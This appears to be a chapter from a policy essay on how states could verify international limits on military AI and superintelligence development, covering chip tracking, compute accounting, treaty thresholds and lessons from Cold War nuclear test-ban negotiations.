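Software is the hardest part to check. Nuclear inspectors can tell whether uranium suits a power station or a bomb by measuring how far it has been enriched. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace separating permitted computations from forbidden ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) draws a similar contrast with the 1987 missile treaty, under which inspectors took neutron readings that experts from both countries could check. Nobody has an equally reliable way to look inside an AI model and establish what it will do.

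In Daley's view, large computing clusters are harder to verify than missile silos, which stay in one place and are easy to recognise, but easier than biotechnology, where the same tank can make beer, vaccines or weapons. A cluster of thousands of chips is hard to miss because it needs a lot of power and cooling, but it may serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency on the same day.

### Four ways to check

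Lamberth and Scharre suggest four approaches to verifying limits on military AI. The most direct is to let inspectors examine the software, but a state could change it after they leave, far more quickly than it could build another missile. Monitoring devices inside the weapons could report any change, or engineers could build the approved program permanently into a chip. Both methods need more development, and alerts could be misread. If one state updated its drones during a crisis to correct a fault, its rival might take the alert as a sign of an impending attack.

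States could instead limit features that anyone can see, such as size, range or payload. Several Cold War treaties did this by restricting whole classes of missile, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. The weakness of such a rule, as with the ban on all small armed drones, is that it has to cover more than the capability it targets. If A has 1,000 small armed drones and only 200 can choose their own targets, A would have to give up all 1,000 for B to check the ban by sight. B might still worry about unarmed commercial drones that A could arm quickly, so the ban could end up affecting delivery companies too. Inspecting the factories that make these drones would reveal trade secrets and how many military drones A could produce in a war.

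States could also regulate how a system behaves. Lamberth and Scharre propose rules for how uncrewed naval vessels should act near other ships, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement. B's crews could watch whether A's vessels kept their distance, so B would not have to see any code. Vaynman and Volpe also recommend managing behaviour when a technology is in the dead zone. But B learns of a violation only when it happens, and a vessel that has behaved well for years could behave differently after an update. This approach also doesn't help with activity that B cannot observe, such as the use of AI in nuclear command.

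The last approach is to restrict computing hardware. Chips are physical objects that a government can count, and a few missing ones matter little if a forbidden project needs thousands. Limits on chips work best against training, since running a finished model takes much less computing power. Once a developer has released a model, or a thief has copied it, the limits do little to stop others from using it. Lamberth and Scharre note that open versions of GPT-3, an early language model, appeared after 14 months. Small military systems would mostly escape limits on chips, so this approach suits a ban on superintelligence much better than a ban on autonomous weapons.

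### Monitoring chips and training

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes in detail how verification could work between countries that expect each other to cheat. The table lists the main steps in order. The readiness estimates come largely from the paper and assume strong political support.

| Step | What would happen | How ready it is |
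|---|---|---|
| **Declare** | Each country lists its AI data centres and the chips in them | Possible within a year |
| **Count** | Inspectors visit and check a random sample of the chips | Possible now, if countries let them in |
| **Guard** | Cameras and controls at the exits show whether chips leave | Under two years. Missile treaties set a precedent |
| **Follow new chips** | Inspectors track chips from the factory to a declared data centre | Feasible while few factories make them |
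| **Search** | Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers look for undeclared sites | Works best for large sites |
| **Account for use** | Operators record what their chips did, and inspectors check the records | Mostly untested |
| **Build in checks** | Secure devices in or beside the chips report or limit their use | Years of development |

Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips, because a secret data centre may be hard to find. Chip factories are easier to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that one company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, that only three firms make the memory they need, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could stop production if monitoring failed.

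Chips that already exist are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an effort by the research group Epoch AI to trace the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips from public sources, which linked 15.7 million to an owner. They think further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Those chips aren't necessarily hidden, and intelligence agencies could presumably trace more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders can still find most sites with 10,000 or more advanced chips, unless the owner is actively hiding them, but are much less likely to find smaller ones. They acknowledge that this figure comes from a single analysis.

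Inspectors have to know what the chips were used for as well as where they are. An operator could log every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the jobs elsewhere to see whether the results match. These checks are meant to show that the logged jobs leave too little computing time for a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues propose gathering chips into declared facilities, partly to make such checks easier.

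Verifying the limit of 10²⁴ operations in their draft treaty could be demanding. By the draft's figures, a run of that size takes about 270,000 chip-hours on H100s. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96 percent of them to rule out such a run. The whole centre could finish the run in a little over a day, so a monthly inspection could come weeks too late.

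A higher limit would be easier to check. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which would forbid training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. At 10²⁷, the same data centre would need about three years to complete a forbidden run, so a violator would have to wait or use many more chips. But this limit would also allow models trained with a thousand times more computing power than the 10²⁴ limit would. A country that fears superintelligence might therefore be unable to check a limit low enough for it to trust.

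Checking the logs is also technically difficult. Repeating a job requires the developer's code, which may be among a government's most valuable secrets, and a data centre that both countries trust not to leak it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that measurements of electricity use alone are weak evidence of how much computing took place, but much stronger evidence if inspectors can also repeat the declared work.

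One alternative that avoids inspecting code is for operators to connect chips in small groups that exchange data quickly internally but only slowly with the outside. Operators could still use these chips to answer users' questions but could not efficiently combine them to train a large model. Scher and Thiergart think existing equipment would be enough for this setup. It would also restrict some harmless work, such as generating video.

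Other designs are further off. A tamper-proof box around each chip could hold a second processor that records or restricts what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart thought a version that fits existing chips might take under two years to design and test, but both countries would have to believe that nobody had built in a secret weakness. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a whole cluster so that it can be checked later, but does not address undeclared computers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes hardware monitoring as feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice".

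No two rival countries have tried the whole system. Most of its simpler parts have worked for other weapons, so inspectors could probably count the chips in a building. It is not known whether they could reliably determine what the chips had been used for if a government were determined to mislead them.

### A limit that wears out

The limit in the draft superintelligence treaty would weaken as training methods improved, possibly much faster than the threefold yearly improvement its drafters cited. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates as high as sixtyfold. At that rate, the computing power needed would fall a hundredfold in just over one year instead of four, which is less time than many treaties take to ratify.

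To keep up, the parties would have to lower the limit repeatedly. In the earlier example, cutting it to a third would leave only about 90,000 chip-hours for a forbidden run, and inspectors would have to account for nearly 99 percent of the month instead of 96. Smaller data centres would also begin to matter. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of the system to fail, because smaller sites are harder to find.

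The erosion might be slower than the headline estimates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as models get larger. If so, a small secret project would gain less from them than a big company does. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), researchers need computing power to discover better methods, so limiting chips may also slow those discoveries.

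But these findings do not guarantee that a limit will last. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that watching declared chips cannot rule out research at small undeclared sites. Daley points out that a finished model can gain abilities without a new training run by spending longer on each problem. He therefore treats training compute as a useful warning sign in the near term and expects that inspectors will later need to watch other things.

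### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that better monitoring can make a deal harder to reach. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to notify each other of very large training runs. To check compliance, each would collect records from the other's data centres. Those records might also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its chips are and how quickly the country could redirect them to military work. A rival could also store the records and learn still more from them five years later, using the AI available then.

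A country that expects its rival to use verification for spying will share less data. The rival then has more doubts about compliance and asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying.

Suppose A needs at least a 50 percent chance of catching a forbidden run, and B will accept at most 3 units of damage to its secrets. With today's tools, seeing all of B's records gives A exactly a 50 percent chance and does 3 units of damage, so they can agree. New AI tools then raise A's chance to 70 percent and the damage to 6 units, so B hands over only half its records. If both effects shrink in proportion, the damage returns to 3 units, but A's chance falls to 35 percent, which is too low for A to agree. Had the damage risen only to 4 units, B could have handed over three-quarters of its records, giving A a chance of about 52 percent, and they could still have agreed. This invented example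 shows that Daley's conclusion holds only if new tools improve spying faster than they improve checking.

His historical example is the dispute over a nuclear test ban. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year in August 1960, after the United States had suggested 20. It withdrew the offer the next year. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy after the Cuban missile crisis and accepted inspections again, but no more than two or three. The Americans came down to ten and then, by February 1963, to seven, but the talks stalled.

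Three and seven were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of a scientific calculation. Even the Kennedy administration disagreed internally about how many inspections it needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer. The American and British envoys told him that they still preferred a complete ban but could accept one that left out underground tests and required no inspections, according to the State Department's *338. Editorial Note*. That proposal became the partial ban of 1963.

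The episode supports Daley's point that politics decides how much verification is enough. It gives weaker support to his claim that better monitoring can narrow the room for agreement. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, written during the deadlock, reported that advances in detecting underground explosions had made the American demand look unwarranted, so better instruments were an argument for fewer inspections. Those instruments, seismographs, could work from outside the Soviet Union and revealed little except explosions and earthquakes. Records from a data centre would reveal much more, which makes the effect Daley fears more plausible for AI than it was for nuclear tests, but nobody has yet observed it.

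Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring so that it reveals only the answer to the agreed question and lets the inspected country see exactly what it has disclosed. He calls this "filterability". Researchers have tested ways of limiting disclosure in a few narrow tasks, but he admits that nobody knows whether these would work against a powerful state. He also wants experts from both countries to test the methods together before their governments take fixed positions. Scientists did this for monitoring nuclear tests, but it took two decades.

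### What each rule would need

The table applies these arguments to the kinds of AI that governments and campaigners have proposed to limit. Most of its entries are inferences. The last column shows only which rule is easier to check, and that rule may still be harder to agree on or do less to reduce fear.

| What the rule covers | What someone must see | Who must allow it | Which rule is easier to check |
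|---|---|---|---|
| **Weapons that choose their own targets** | The software in use, including later updates | The armed forces that own them | Neither. A human-approval rule and a ban both depend on hidden software |
| **All small armed drones** | The aircraft and its weapons | Nobody for drones in the open, the owner for those in storage | Categorical. One drone is a breach, whereas a cap requires a count |
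| **Uncrewed ships near a rival's forces** | How the ships behave | Nobody. The rival's crews can watch | Conditional. A ban would also cover ships out of sight |
| **AI in nuclear launch decisions** | Command procedures and software | A government, for its most secret systems | Neither |
| **AI tools for cyber attack** | Models, code and what their owners intend | Governments and private companies | Neither |
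| **Intrusions into power grids** | Hostile code, and evidence of who put it there | The grid's owner, usually in the victim's own country | Categorical. No one has to judge whether the intruder meant only to spy |
| **Very large training runs** | Chips, records of their use and undeclared sites | Governments, data centre operators and chip makers | Categorical, slightly. Both rules require a search for secret runs, but conditions also require checks on declared ones |
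| **Research that could lead to superintelligence** | What researchers are working on and why | Laboratories, universities and their governments | Neither. Both require judging individual projects |
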